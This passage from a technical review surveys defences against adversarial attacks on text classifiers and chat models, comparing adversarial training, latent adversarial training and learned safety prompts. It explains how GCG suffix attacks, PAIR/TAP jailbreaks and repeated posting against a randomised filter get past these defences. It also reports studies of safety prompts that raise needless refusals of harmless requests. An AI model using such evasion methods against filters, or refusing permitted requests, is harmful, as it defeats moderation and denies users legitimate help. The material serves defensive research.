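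Le and colleagues argue that repeating a query reveals nothing new, because the noise doesn't change the experts' ranking when $\tau$ is small enough, but their formula contradicts this. It adds the noise before dividing by $\tau$, so $\tau$ affects how strongly the top expert dominates but not which expert ranks first. If two experts have $w$ values of 2 and 1, the second gets the larger weight in 27% of queries, whatever the value of $\tau$.

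Random answers can also help an attacker who only needs to succeed once. If an abusive comment has a 30% chance of passing the filter, posting it five times gives an 83% chance that at least one copy gets through.

Averaging would not remove all of the protection, because the experts' weights also depend on the text itself. Le and colleagues tested a version with diverse experts but no random weighting, which gives a rough idea of what would remain. Under TextFooler, it raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 6% to 7% on film reviews, from 10% to 22% on hate speech and from 37% to 80% on clickbait. The full method reached 39%, 37% and 93%. Averaging might therefore remove nearly all of the protection on film reviews but much less on clickbait, though Le and colleagues did not run such an attack.

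### Modules for a finished classifier

Three other modules do not change the output layer. PlugAT (Zheng and colleagues) is an adversarially trained prefix. DiffuseDef (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) removes noise from the activations just before the output layer. ProTransformer (Hou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) changes how each attention layer combines information and needs no training. All three papers include tests with BERT on IMDB. The arrows compare each defended model with the ordinary BERT in the same paper.

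| Module | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | Parameters trained | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlugAT | 94.2 → 93.9 | 12.2 → 36.1 | 25.8 → 44.7 | 9.9 million | Fixed prefix, no timing reported |
| DiffuseDef with FreeLB++ | 93.3 → 94.4 | 7.7 → 82.1 | 8.3 → 83.0 | 10 million, after adversarial training of all 110 million | 5.8 times the operations |
| ProTransformer, five steps | 92.3 → 93.5 | 11.8 → 22.1 | 11.3 → 44.6 | None | 3.2 times as long |

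The attack settings differ between papers, and FreeLB++ alone accounts for a large part of DiffuseDef's gain, with 44.2% under TextFooler.

**PlugAT** puts five trained vectors in front of the text and another 35 at every layer. Nearly all of its 9.9 million trained parameters appear to belong to a network that generates the prefix. If that network can be discarded after training, as in Li and Liang's method, the prefix that remains has at most about 650,000 numbers.

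To protect clean accuracy, PlugAT rejects some perturbations during training. For a clean text $x$ and its perturbed version $x'$, it checks whether

$$-\nabla L(x)^\top \nabla L(x') > 0$$

If so, the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, and an update that lowers the loss on $x'$ would raise it on $x$. The algorithm then goes back to the previous perturbation. On SST-2, this check raised clean accuracy from 91.5% to 92.6% and lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 21.5% to 20.8%.

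Surprisingly, PlugAT was slightly more robust than adversarial fine-tuning of the whole model. Under TextFooler, it beat fine-tuning with projected gradient descent by 20.8% to 16.5% on SST-2 and by 36.1% to 34.5% on IMDB, and it trained four to six times faster. Yang and Liu found full fine-tuning more robust with GPT-2, but their prefix may have been too short. It had ten positions, and in Zheng and colleagues' tests robustness kept improving up to about 35. PlugAT also works with an already deployed classifier, so its prefix doesn't have to teach the model the task. It may therefore be better to fine-tune a model normally and then train a prefix for robustness than to train one prefix to do both.

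The module can also work on a related task it wasn't trained on. Zheng and colleagues trained it on SST-2's short sentences and attached it to a BERT fine-tuned on IMDB's long reviews. Accuracy under TextFooler was 34.0%, about two points lower than with a module trained on IMDB. When they trained the module on IMDB and used it on SST-2, accuracy was 10.3%, half of what training on SST-2 itself achieves.

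**ProTransformer** treats an altered word as a statistical outlier. An ordinary attention layer computes a weighted average of vectors $v_j$, one per token, with attention weights $a_j$. A single extreme vector can pull this average a long way. Hou and colleagues start from the ordinary average $z$ and repeatedly replace it with

$$z \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j a_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j w_j}, \qquad w_j = \max\left(\frac{1}{\|v_j - z\|} - \frac{1}{\gamma}, \, 0\right)$$

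Vectors far from the current average count for less, and those further away than $\gamma$ don't count at all.

Suppose four tokens have the values 1, 2, 3 and 2, with equal attention. Their average is 2. An attack changes the last value to 10, which moves the average to 4. The tokens' distances from this new average are 3, 2, 1 and 6. With $\gamma = 4$, the altered token therefore gets no weight, and the first step brings the average down to 2.62. Two more steps bring it to 2.32. The method would work less well if the attacker changed several tokens in the same direction, because they would pull the average towards themselves and no longer look like outliers.

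On AG's News, three steps of ProTransformer's modified attention raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 19.7% to 37.8%, close to FreeLB's 38.0%, and lowered clean accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. Inference took 14.3 milliseconds instead of 6.1. RoBERTa gained less, going from 13.0% to 24.4% under attack. Training BERT on texts altered by TextFooler gave 42.1% accuracy under attack, and adding the modified attention raised this to 56.8%. ProTransformer contains no randomness, so attacks that query the model get consistent scores, which makes its modest gains easier to trust than SHIELD's.

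**DiffuseDef** borrows from image generators that learn to turn noise into pictures. Li and colleagues freeze a trained classifier and add one extra layer, which learns to predict the random noise $\varepsilon$ in

$$h_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t} \, h + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t} \, \varepsilon$$

where $h$ contains the activations for a clean text and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks as the noise level $t$ rises. At test time, the system makes ten copies of a text's activations, adds a little noise to each, removes predicted noise in five steps, and classifies the average of the copies.

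On AG's News, adding DiffuseDef to a FreeLB++ model raised accuracy under TextFooler from 54.7% to 84.5% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 94.8%. Li and colleagues list DiffuseDef's training time as 1.1 times that of ordinary fine-tuning, but this appears to exclude the earlier FreeLB++ training, which takes 10.5 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Starting from an ordinary classifier is much faster and still gave 80.3% under attack. Using one denoising step instead of five cuts computation at test time from 5.8 to 2.1 times BERT's, and the number of steps hardly affected robustness.

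It is unclear how much of this gain comes from removing the attacker's changes. Denoising reduced the average distance between the activations of clean and attacked texts by only 15%, from 12.53 to 10.66, which seems little for a 30-point gain in accuracy. Li and colleagues say that the randomness makes it harder for attacks to find vulnerable words. But random scores can't fully explain the gain either, because averaging ten copies raised accuracy from 64.2% to 84.5%, even though it should make the scores more consistent.

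On IMDB, attacks that use the model's gradients were more effective against DiffuseDef. Its accuracy was 50.3% under T-PGD and 28.2% under SemAttack, compared with 82.1% under TextFooler. DiffuseDef still helped considerably, since FreeLB++ alone scored 15.5% under T-PGD and 3.4% under SemAttack.

Later work has not settled how well DiffuseDef would withstand an adaptive attack. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports that no adaptive attacker has yet followed the gradient through the denoising steps of any text defence it surveys, including DiffuseDef. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes attacks that do this against other defences based on repeated random denoising, and reports substantial vulnerabilities. Those defences usually clean up an image before classifying it, so the result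 applies to DiffuseDef only by analogy. But the attack should be easier to run on DiffuseDef, because its denoiser is a single layer and the gradient passes through it only five times, though the attacker would also have to average the gradient over many random draws.

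## Suffix attacks on classifiers built from large language models

Most of the classifiers discussed so far have fewer than 400 million weights. Developers also build spam filters and content moderators from models with billions of weights, and adversarially training all the weights of such a model takes far more computation. In the experiments below, the attacker usually appends ten tokens to the original text without changing the text itself.

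### Larger models and adversarial training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) designed the tests that later work has reused. They replaced the layer that predicts the next token in Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with one that predicts a label, then fine-tuned each model on 20,000 examples per task. The tasks include detecting spam, rating IMDB reviews and checking whether two passwords are the same (PasswordMatch).

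Their main attack, GCG, first appends ten arbitrary tokens to the text. In each round, it uses the gradient to list 256 promising replacements for each token, tries 128 of them and keeps the best. A simpler attack, RandomToken, repeatedly draws ten random tokens until the label flips or the budget runs out.

A larger model is not reliably more robust. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia classifier (7.6 million weights) and less than 20% of the time against the largest (11.6 billion). On spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million.

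Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training texts with GCG, added the attacked texts to a pool and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on clean data usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation, because each round takes longer.

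Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used the published data to estimate how the computation needed for adversarial training grows with model size. For spam, the computation needed to bring GCG's success rate below 10% grows as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of weights (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much computation for adversarial training, compared with ten times as much for pretraining on the same text. The exponents for IMDB and PasswordMatch are 0.35 and 0.40. When the training used RandomToken instead of GCG, no model reached the target.

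These exponents may be too low. Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and strengthened the training attacks more slowly for the small models. Canale points out that this probably inflated the compute figures for the small models. The four smallest models shared a training schedule, but their sizes span too narrow a range to show whether the exponents are too low (the interval for their exponent runs from −0.37 to 0.87).

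For a model of a given size, doubling the amount of adversarial training also increased the computation an attacker needed to keep the same success rate, but by less than double. In absolute terms, the defence still seems to need little computation. On spam, adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining computation cut the success rate of one GCG attack from 50% to below 10%. The attack used 0.0001% per text, so attacking ten texts took as much computation as the training.

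In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) found that GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate on the 7B version of the chat model Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5B version. The larger model has 14 times as many weights, so most of that increase comes from the extra computation needed to run it. Attacks based on prompt templates, which take little computation, needed only 2.8 times as much on the larger model.

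### Perturbing activations instead of tokens

Searching for tokens takes most of the compute in this kind of training. By the last rounds, Howe and colleagues ran GCG for 64 iterations, or 8,192 forward passes per attacked text. They suggested that perturbing the model's activations would find training attacks more efficiently.

That method is latent adversarial training, or LAT. It works like training on perturbed embeddings, except that the perturbation $\delta$ applies to the activations $H_l(x)$ at some layer $l$ inside the model:

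$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ L(y \mid x; \theta) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(y \mid H_l(x) + \delta; \theta) \right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean text, and $\lambda$ weights the adversarial term. The attacker finds $\delta$ by projected gradient descent, as before.

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) argue that inner layers represent text more abstractly than the embeddings do. A small change to the activations in those layers might therefore reproduce the effect of many different attacks, including ones nobody has found yet. However, some perturbed activations, like some perturbed embeddings, correspond to no possible text.

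For text classification, they trained DeBERTa-v3-large to recognise descriptions of people being injured, perturbed layer 3 of 24, and tested the model on adversarial texts written by people. LAT improved the trade-off between clean and robust performance by only about 1% compared with perturbing the embeddings. They also found LAT sensitive to the choice of layer and had no principled way to choose $\epsilon$.

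LAT's clearer advantage over GCG is speed. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that a training step for Llama-3.1-8B takes 167 trillion operations with LAT and 3,750 trillion with GCG. LAT still spends about two thirds of its computation on the inner loop.

Their formulas show why. A forward pass over $T$ tokens takes about $2NT$ operations. Each inner step needs one forward pass, plus a backward pass from the output down to the perturbed layer, which takes $2\rho NT$ if a share $\rho$ of the layers lies above it. The rest of the training step takes $14NT$, most of it for computing the gradients of the weights. With $k$ inner steps, the total is

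$$2k(1 + \rho)NT + 14NT$$

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and He and colleagues perturb layer 4 (counting from zero), so $\rho = 27/32$. With eight inner steps, the inner loop takes $29.5NT$ of the $43.5NT$ total, or 68%. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a LAT set-up for chat models that uses 16 inner steps.

### A correction in one layer

He and colleagues try to make both parts of the training step cheaper. To reduce the work outside the inner loop, they freeze the classifier and train only a small correction to its activations at one layer. The correction comes from *ReFT* (2024), short for representation fine-tuning, which was designed for adapting models to new tasks with 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. It changes an activation $h$ to

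$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top (Wh + b - Rh)$$

The $r$ rows of $R$ are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and $Rh$ gives the activation's coordinates along them. ReFT replaces these coordinates with $Wh + b$ and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. $R$, $W$ and $b$ are learned during training.

In the earlier toy model, an attack moved an activation from $(4, 3)$ to $(2, 4)$. Suppose ReFT has learned the single direction $(-0.6, 0.8)$, with $W$ and $b$ both zero. The attacked activation has coordinate 2 along this direction. Replacing it with 0 gives $(3.2, 2.4)$, the same point that Yang and Liu's method reached after five gradient steps. ReFT needs only one calculation because it learned the correction during training.

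This defence needs a much higher rank $r$ than ordinary adaptation, which often needs only a few directions. With Llama on IMDB, GCG's success rate fell from 94% at $r = 4$ to 87% at 16, 56% at 32 and 15% at 64. The rate was still falling steeply at 64, the highest rank He and colleagues tested, so a higher rank might give more protection.

With $r = 64$, the correction for Llama has about 524,000 parameters, which take up 1MB at two bytes each. However, each task still needs its own 15GB classifier, because He and colleagues fine-tune all the model's weights on clean data before freezing them.

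### Why correcting the last token is not enough

These classifiers read the label from the activation at the last token. Correcting that position alone is not enough, because attention in the next layer computes a weighted sum over all positions, which brings in the disturbance from the other suffix tokens.

Suppose an attack shifts the contribution of each of ten suffix positions by 1 in the same direction, and the last position gives 5% of its attention to each of the ten, including itself. Its attention output then shifts by 0.5. Correcting only the last position, even perfectly, would reduce this shift to 0.45. Correcting all ten positions to within 0.1 each would reduce it to at most 0.05.

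He and colleagues prove a general version. Let $o_T$ be the attention output at the last position $T$ for the clean text, and $\hat{o}_T$ the output after the attack and the correction. If the suffix has $k$ tokens and only the last one receives a correction, then

$$\|\hat{o}_T - o_T\| \ge \left\| \sum_{t=T-k+1}^{T-1} \alpha_t W_V \Delta_t \right\| - E_{\text{attn}} - E_T$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the shift in the activation at position $t$, $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight from the last position to position $t$, and the matrix $W_V$ determines what that position contributes. $E_T$ accounts for any error left at the last position, and $E_{\text{attn}}$ accounts for changes in the attention weights.

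The inequality proves a leak when the shifts all point the same way, the attack hardly changes the attention weights and the last position is almost fully repaired. If the two subtracted terms are large, the right-hand side is negative and the inequality proves nothing. The theorem therefore shows that correcting one position can fail, but not that it always does.

A second theorem covers a correction shared by a window of positions. If the correction brings every activation in the window to within $\epsilon$ of its clean value, the error in the attention output is at most a constant times $\epsilon$, where the constant grows with the length of the window. The theorem assumes that training finds such a correction, which is the difficult part, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem.

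GCG had a 97% success rate against an undefended Pythia-1.4B classifier on IMDB. Correcting only the last token reduced this to 61%, and correcting the last 20 tokens reduced it to 26% with no change in clean accuracy. Corrections in early or middle layers worked much better than those near the output, perhaps because the disturbance has already spread through most of the network by the later layers.

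### Generating the attacks on a smaller copy

To speed up the inner loop, He and colleagues search for the perturbation on a pruned copy of the classifier. They then apply it to the full classifier and train the correction there. The copy is needed only during training.

Each layer of these models has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which expands every activation into a longer list of numbers, called neurons, and compresses it again. The feed-forward parts hold about two thirds of the weights. He and colleagues remove the 25% of neurons with the lowest scores, where a neuron's score is

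$$s_j = \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_t \left| a_{t,j} \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{t,j}} \right|$$

and $a_{t,j}$ is its value at position $t$ in a small sample of clean training texts. Removing a neuron sets its value to zero, which changes the loss by roughly its value times the gradient. A neuron with value 5 and gradient 0.01 scores 0.05, while one with value 0.5 and gradient 1 scores 0.5. The quieter neuron matters ten times as much.

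This selection rule is essential. With Pythia on IMDB, removing 25% of the neurons by score raised GCG's success rate against the trained classifier from 26% to 33%. Removing the same number at random raised it to 95%, so the training gave almost no protection. Removing half of the neurons by score raised it to 89%.

On EnronSpam, the spam dataset, removing 25% of the neurons lowered the success rate from 26% to 8%. He and colleagues suggest that pruning removed neurons irrelevant to the task and gave the search a cleaner direction. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Better Transferability via Masking Unimportant Parameters* (2023) similarly argues that masking a model's less important parameters stops an attack from overfitting to that model. But each success rate was measured on only 100 texts, and removing half of the neurons on EnronSpam raised the rate to 76%.

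He and colleagues report that pruning cuts the computation per training step by about 20%. By their formula, training the unpruned classifier with six inner steps instead of eight would reduce computation by about as much, and would be a useful comparison.

Reusing activations could save far more computation. The perturbation affects only the last 20 positions, and in these models no position depends on later ones, so the activations at all earlier positions are the same in every inner step. A program could compute them once and then rerun only the last 20 positions. For a 512-token text, this would cut the inner loop to about 4% of its current computation. For full LAT on Llama, that would reduce the total by about 65% without changing the perturbations. The saving in time would be smaller, since GPUs handle short inputs less efficiently, and very short texts would gain little. Suffix attacks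 already reuse activations in this way, and Howe and colleagues note that attacks at the start of a text are much slower because they cannot.

### What the savings cost

The table compares the complete method (LAT-ReFT with a pruned copy) to three baselines on IMDB. R2D2, in the version Howe and colleagues used, trains the model on GCG attacks. CAT trains LoRA matrices against ten-step perturbations of the embeddings. The attack columns show success rates, so lower is better.

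| Model | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | RandomToken (%) | GCG (%) | Parameters trained (%) | Trillion operations per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No defence | 98 | 93 | 97 | – | – |
| | R2D2 | 100 | 8 | 58 | 100 | 3,750.4 |
| | Full LAT | 95 | 0 | 2 | 100 | 167.0 |
| | CAT (LoRA) | 98 | 1 | 8 | 0.56 | 184.5 |
| | LAT-ReFT | 98 | 5 | 15 | 0.0066 | 139.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | No defence | 100 | 98 | 99 | – | – |
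| | R2D2 | 96 | 7 | 35 | 100 | 331.2 |
| | Full LAT | 95 | 6 | 10 | 100 | 66.4 |
| | CAT (LoRA) | 97 | 3 | 35 | 0.96 | 75.9 |
| | LAT-ReFT | 98 | 38 | 26 | 0.0085 | 39.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | No defence | 97 | 73 | 97 | – | – |
| | R2D2 | 100 | 5 | 19 | 100 | 161.7 |
| | Full LAT | 96 | 1 | 14 | 100 | 28.6 |
| | CAT (LoRA) | 98 | 4 | 19 | 0.95 | 32.2 |
| | LAT-ReFT | 94 | 14 | 33 | 0.0203 | 19.6 |

He and colleagues report that the method uses 29.6% less computation per step than full LAT, with 0.0118% of the parameters trained, "at a moderate cost in robustness". GCG's average success rate rises from 9% with full LAT to 25%. The share of texts classified correctly under attack falls from about 93% to 83% on Llama, from 86% to 73% on Qwen and from 83% to 63% on Pythia. Clean accuracy is three points higher than with full LAT on the two larger models and two points lower on Pythia.

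Whether that is moderate depends on which other defences the developer has the computing power to run. LAT-ReFT is far better than no defence, but it saves less than a third of CAT's computation, which seems small given how many more attacks succeed. Under GCG, LAT-ReFT did worse than the LoRA baseline on Llama and Pythia but better on Qwen, while training about 50 to 110 times fewer parameters. CAT used more computation partly because it took ten inner steps and LAT-ReFT took eight. With eight, CAT would need about 154 trillion operations on Llama, only 10% more than LAT-ReFT.

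The saving also varies widely around its average, from 16% on Llama to 31% on Pythia and 41% on Qwen. The Llama figure appears to leave out the pruning, because the formula gives almost exactly the published 139.8 trillion operations for a full-size copy and about 120 trillion for a pruned one. If that run used a full-size copy, Llama's 15% success rate doesn't include any loss from pruning. Nearly five percentage points of each saving come from an extra forward pass that the LAT baseline makes only to record the shape of the activations.

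On H200 GPUs, a step took 32% less time than with full LAT on Pythia, which supports the estimate, but only 13% less on Qwen. These savings are per step, so the total depends on how many steps each method needs. Peak memory use fell by a larger share, from 25.4GB to 11.0GB on Pythia and from 56.4GB to 14.8GB on Qwen, which could let a developer train on a much cheaper GPU.

Two other datasets, tested only with Pythia, give a different ranking. The figures are again attack success rates in per cent.

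| Training | EnronSpam, RandomToken | EnronSpam, GCG | PasswordMatch, RandomToken | PasswordMatch, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55 | 96 | 92 | 92 |
| R2D2 | 3 | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| Full LAT | 11 | 29 | 51 | 88 |
| LAT-ReFT | 2 | 8 | 52 | 52 |

LAT-ReFT beat full LAT under GCG on both. He et al. describe a search for the best LAT settings only for IMDB, so the baseline may be weaker here. PasswordMatch is a poor fit for either method because its inputs have only 12 to 20 tokens and the attacker adds ten more. Training on real GCG attacks worked far better on PasswordMatch.

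The R2D2 results may overstate how well the method works, because it took its training attacks from the same set of texts that He and colleagues used for testing. This overlap could explain why R2D2 reached 100% clean accuracy on IMDB, while the ordinary Llama and Pythia classifiers scored 97.1% and 94.4% on the much larger validation set.

### Stronger attacks and other positions

GCG ran against the complete defended classifier, including the ReFT correction, and used its exact gradient. But the attack had only ten rounds, each replacing one token. Howe and colleagues gave GCG up to 128 rounds against their adversarially trained classifiers, and found that its success rate rises smoothly with computation. The success rates in the tables are therefore probably well below what an attacker would achieve with more rounds.

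The Qwen results support the same conclusion. RandomToken succeeded against LAT-ReFT 38% of the time and GCG 26%, even though GCG uses the gradient. He and colleagues suggest that random suffixes exploit a bias towards positive labels that GCG does not. An attacker can try both, so the true success rate is at least 38%.

An attacker can also insert the tokens somewhere other than the end of the text. He et al. tested this on Pythia and IMDB with the unpruned version of their method. When the tokens were 90% of the way through the review, the defence cut GCG's success rate from 58% to 34%. When they were at the start, the rate barely changed, from 26% to 24%. The defence thus helps somewhat outside its window, but an attacker who knows where the window is would succeed more often by inserting the tokens before it (34%) than after the text (26%).

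Adversarial training of the whole model has a similar weakness. Howe and colleagues found that large models trained on suffix attacks kept most of their robustness when the adversarial tokens were inserted 90% of the way through the text, while small models kept less. No model reliably resisted tokens at the start. For models that score texts, Tamber and colleagues found that training on GCG-style token swaps did not reliably protect against inserted content either. Varying the attack's position during training is an obvious remedy, but LAT-ReFT would then need a wider window, so reuse could save less computation.

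## Learned prefixes and system prompts for frozen chat models

Yang and Liu's prefix makes a frozen GPT-2 classify film reviews, and a similar prefix can make a frozen chat model refuse harmful requests. Every conversation with a chat model already begins with a kind of prefix, the system prompt, in which the developer tells the model how to behave. Developers usually write it by hand, but the defences below optimise it as a short string of tokens or a sequence of vectors.

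### Two goals in one loss

A prefix that made the model refuse everything would stop every attack, so the objective needs a second part that rewards ordinary answers. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, look for a prefix $p$ that minimises

$$\alpha \, L(y_{\text{ans}} \mid p, x') + (1 - \alpha) \, L(y_{\text{ref}} \mid p, x, s)$$

where $L$ is minus the log of the probability that the model gives to a reply. The first term rewards a normal answer to a harmless request $x'$. The second rewards a refusal when a harmful request $x$ comes with an attack string $s$. The attacker looks for the string that makes an agreeing reply most probable while the current prefix is in place. Prompt adversarial tuning (PAT) alternates between the two searches. This is adversarial training with tokens in place of weights.

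The weight $\alpha$ determines which prefix has the lower loss. Suppose prefix A makes the model refuse attacked requests with probability 0.99 and answer harmless ones with probability 0.60, while prefix B gives 0.90 and 0.95. With $\alpha = 0.5$, B has the lower loss, 0.08 compared with 0.26 for A. With $\alpha = 0.1$, A has the lower loss, 0.06 compared with 0.10 for B. In practice, Mo and colleagues found that a smaller $\alpha$ meant fewer successful attacks but lower scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A very long prefix had a similar effect.

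*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) leaves out the first term, which amounts to setting $\alpha$ to zero. Its method, robust prompt optimisation (RPO), also puts the defensive string after the user's message instead of before it. While PAT trains only against GCG-style strings, RPO tries three kinds of attack on each training request and keeps the most damaging, repeating this choice every 50 steps.

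### Optimised tokens

Both methods choose their tokens with GCG's search. The result is plain text, so a defender can train it on an open model and then paste it into the prompt of a closed one. PAT's prefix has 15 tokens and is trained on 25 harmful requests and 100 search-engine questions. RPO's string has 20 tokens and is trained on 25 harmful requests. Going by the published settings, RPO's training scores about 800,000 string-request pairs, and PAT's scores about 3.8 million, a third of them for the attacker. Zhou and colleagues report that training RPO's string takes a few hours on one A100 GPU. After training, the only added computation is processing 15 or 20 more tokens per request.

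The table gives attack success rates as percentages. AutoDAN uses gradients, as GCG does, but also favours readable text, while PAIR and TAP use a second language model to rewrite the request. Vicuna and Llama-2 are open chat models, and Vicuna has had much less safety training.

| Defence and model | Attack | No defence | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attack aimed at the defended system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
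| PAT, Vicuna-7B | GCG | 92 | 1 | 23 |
| | AutoDAN | 72 | 5 | 37 |
| | PAIR | 79 | 1 | 21 |
| | TAP | 55 | 2 | 18 |
| PAT, Llama-2-7B | GCG | 36 | 0 | 12 |
| | AutoDAN | 20 | 2 | 9 |
| | PAIR | 60 | 1 | 15 |
| | TAP | 47 | 1 | 13 |
| RPO, Vicuna-13B | GCG | 58 | 0 | 1 |
| | PAIR | 82 | 16 | 20 |
| RPO, Llama-2-7B | GCG | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| | PAIR | 4 | 0 | 0 |

On Vicuna, attackers who knew about PAT succeeded about eleven times as often as those who did not, but only a third as often as attackers did against the undefended model. Mo and colleagues argue that robustness to a fully informed attacker is too demanding a goal for chat models and that the defender can keep the prefix hidden. By Kerckhoffs's principle, hiding the prefix is acceptable only if it works like a key, which the defender can replace when it leaks.

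The attack success rates reported for PAT may also be too low. For GCG and AutoDAN, an attack counts as a failure if the reply contains any phrase from a list that includes "As an", "Hello" and "It seems", all of which can occur in a harmful answer. For PAIR and TAP, an attack counts as a success only if GPT-4 rates the reply ten out of ten for harm.

Adaptive attacks barely weaken RPO in this test, but it does much worse on a different set of requests. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, RPO cut PAIR's success rate against GPT-4 from 50% to 6%. On HarmBench, which has 400 requests from a wider range of categories, the rate fell only from 33.8% to 31.2%. RPO's training included PAIR, so the difference must come from the requests, the judge or the way the attack was run, rather than from an unfamiliar attack. Averaged over six attacks on HarmBench,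 RPO lowered the success rate from 48.0% to 29.6% on Vicuna and from 19.2% to 15.7% on GPT-4.

Zhou and colleagues also prove a bound for attacks absent from training, but it offers little reassurance. They define the benefit by comparing the defended model under the training attacks with the undefended model under new attacks, so the comparison never includes the defended model under a new attack.

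The effect on general ability depends on the model. MT-bench scores conversations out of ten, and MMLU gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | PAT, MT-bench | PAT, MMLU | RPO, MT-bench | RPO, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (7B for PAT, 13B for RPO) | 6.55 → 6.68 | 51.2 → 50.9 | 6.57 → 5.96 | 50 → 49 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.75 → 6.78 | 50.5 → 50.2 | 6.18 → 6.05 | 46 → 46 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.39 → 8.06 | 64.6 → 60.8 | 8.32 → 7.81 | 68 → 66 |
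| GPT-4 | 9.32 → 8.77 | 78.8 → 77.3 | 9.32 → 9.20 | 85 → 85 |

PAT barely lowered scores on the two models for which Mo and colleagues trained a prefix. On the GPT models, which used a prefix trained on Vicuna, both scores fell. RPO lowered the conversation score on all four models, as one might expect, since its objective has no term for ordinary answers.

Zhou and colleagues report that RPO causes no needless refusals. It sometimes leads the model to comment on the strange string RPO adds to the end of the message, mostly when the request is short. They suggest adding the string only to longer requests, since strong attacks tend to be long, but an attacker who knew the cutoff would have a reason to stay below it.

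### Refusing more or refusing better

MMLU and MT-bench are poor tests of needless refusal because their questions rarely sound dangerous. The difficult cases are harmless requests, such as asking for a crime story, that resemble harmful ones. Even a handwritten safety prompt can make a model refuse more of these requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested 100 sensitive but harmless requests at three context lengths. Adding a safety prompt raised the refusal rate from 4.7% to 11.7% on GPT-oss-20b and from 2.3% to 13.3% on GPT-5.2.

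A higher refusal rate on harmful requests can mean that the model distinguishes them better or that it refuses everything more readily. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two with signal detection theory. If $H$ is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and $F$ the share of safe ones, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[ z(H) + z(F) \right]$$

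where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. The first number, $d'$, measures how well refusals separate unsafe from safe requests. The second, $c$, falls as the model becomes readier to refuse. A model that refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones has $d' = 2$ and $c = 0$. If a stricter prompt raises these rates to 98% and 50%, $d'$ is still about 2 and $c$ is about $-1$. The model has become stricter without becoming more discerning.

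Gupta and Tanwisuth tested eight kinds of handwritten system prompt on 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Prompts that stressed refusal gave a lower $c$ than prompts that stressed answering on every model (0.30 versus 0.55 on average). More explicit instructions lowered $c$ from 0.51 to 0.36 but raised $d'$ only from 2.36 to 2.41. Handwritten prompts therefore mostly trade one kind of error for the other. A learned prompt would be more useful if it could raise $d'$.

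### Sysformer

Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Sysformer*, train a network that rewrites the system prompt for each request. It starts from the embeddings $E[S]$ of an ordinary written prompt and passes them through two rounds of attention:

$$\hat{S}^{(0)} = E[S], \qquad \hat{S}^{(l)} = \mathrm{CrossAttn}\big(\mathrm{SelfAttn}(\hat{S}^{(l-1)}), \, E[P]\big), \quad l = 1, 2$$

Self-attention mixes information among the system prompt's vectors, and cross-attention gives each of them a weighted mixture of the embeddings $E[P]$ of the user's message. This produces the same number of rewritten vectors, which the frozen model receives in place of the system prompt, followed by the unaltered message.

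Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

$$w_{\text{ref}} L_{\text{ref}} + w_{\text{compl}} L_{\text{compl}} + w_{\text{class}} L_{\text{class}} + w_{\text{recon}} L_{\text{recon}}$$

$L_{\text{ref}}$ rewards a fixed refusal sentence after harmful requests. For safe requests, $L_{\text{compl}}$ rewards either a stock opening ("Sure here is ...") or the model's own earlier answer. $L_{\text{class}}$ trains a linear classifier to tell harmful from safe requests by the model's final activation, which pushes the activations of the two groups apart. $L_{\text{recon}}$ penalises the squared distance between the rewritten prompt and the original to preserve the developer's instructions. Some runs also train on ordinary instructions and answers.

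Sharma and colleagues compared Sysformer with the written prompt, a fixed sequence of vectors trained on the same losses, and LoRA, which changes the model. The table shows each model's refusal rates on harmful and safe JailbreakBench requests, in percent, followed by $d'$, calculated from these rates with the small-sample correction that Gupta and Tanwisuth use.

| Model | Written prompt | Fixed learned vectors | Sysformer | LoRA |
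|---|---|---|---|---|
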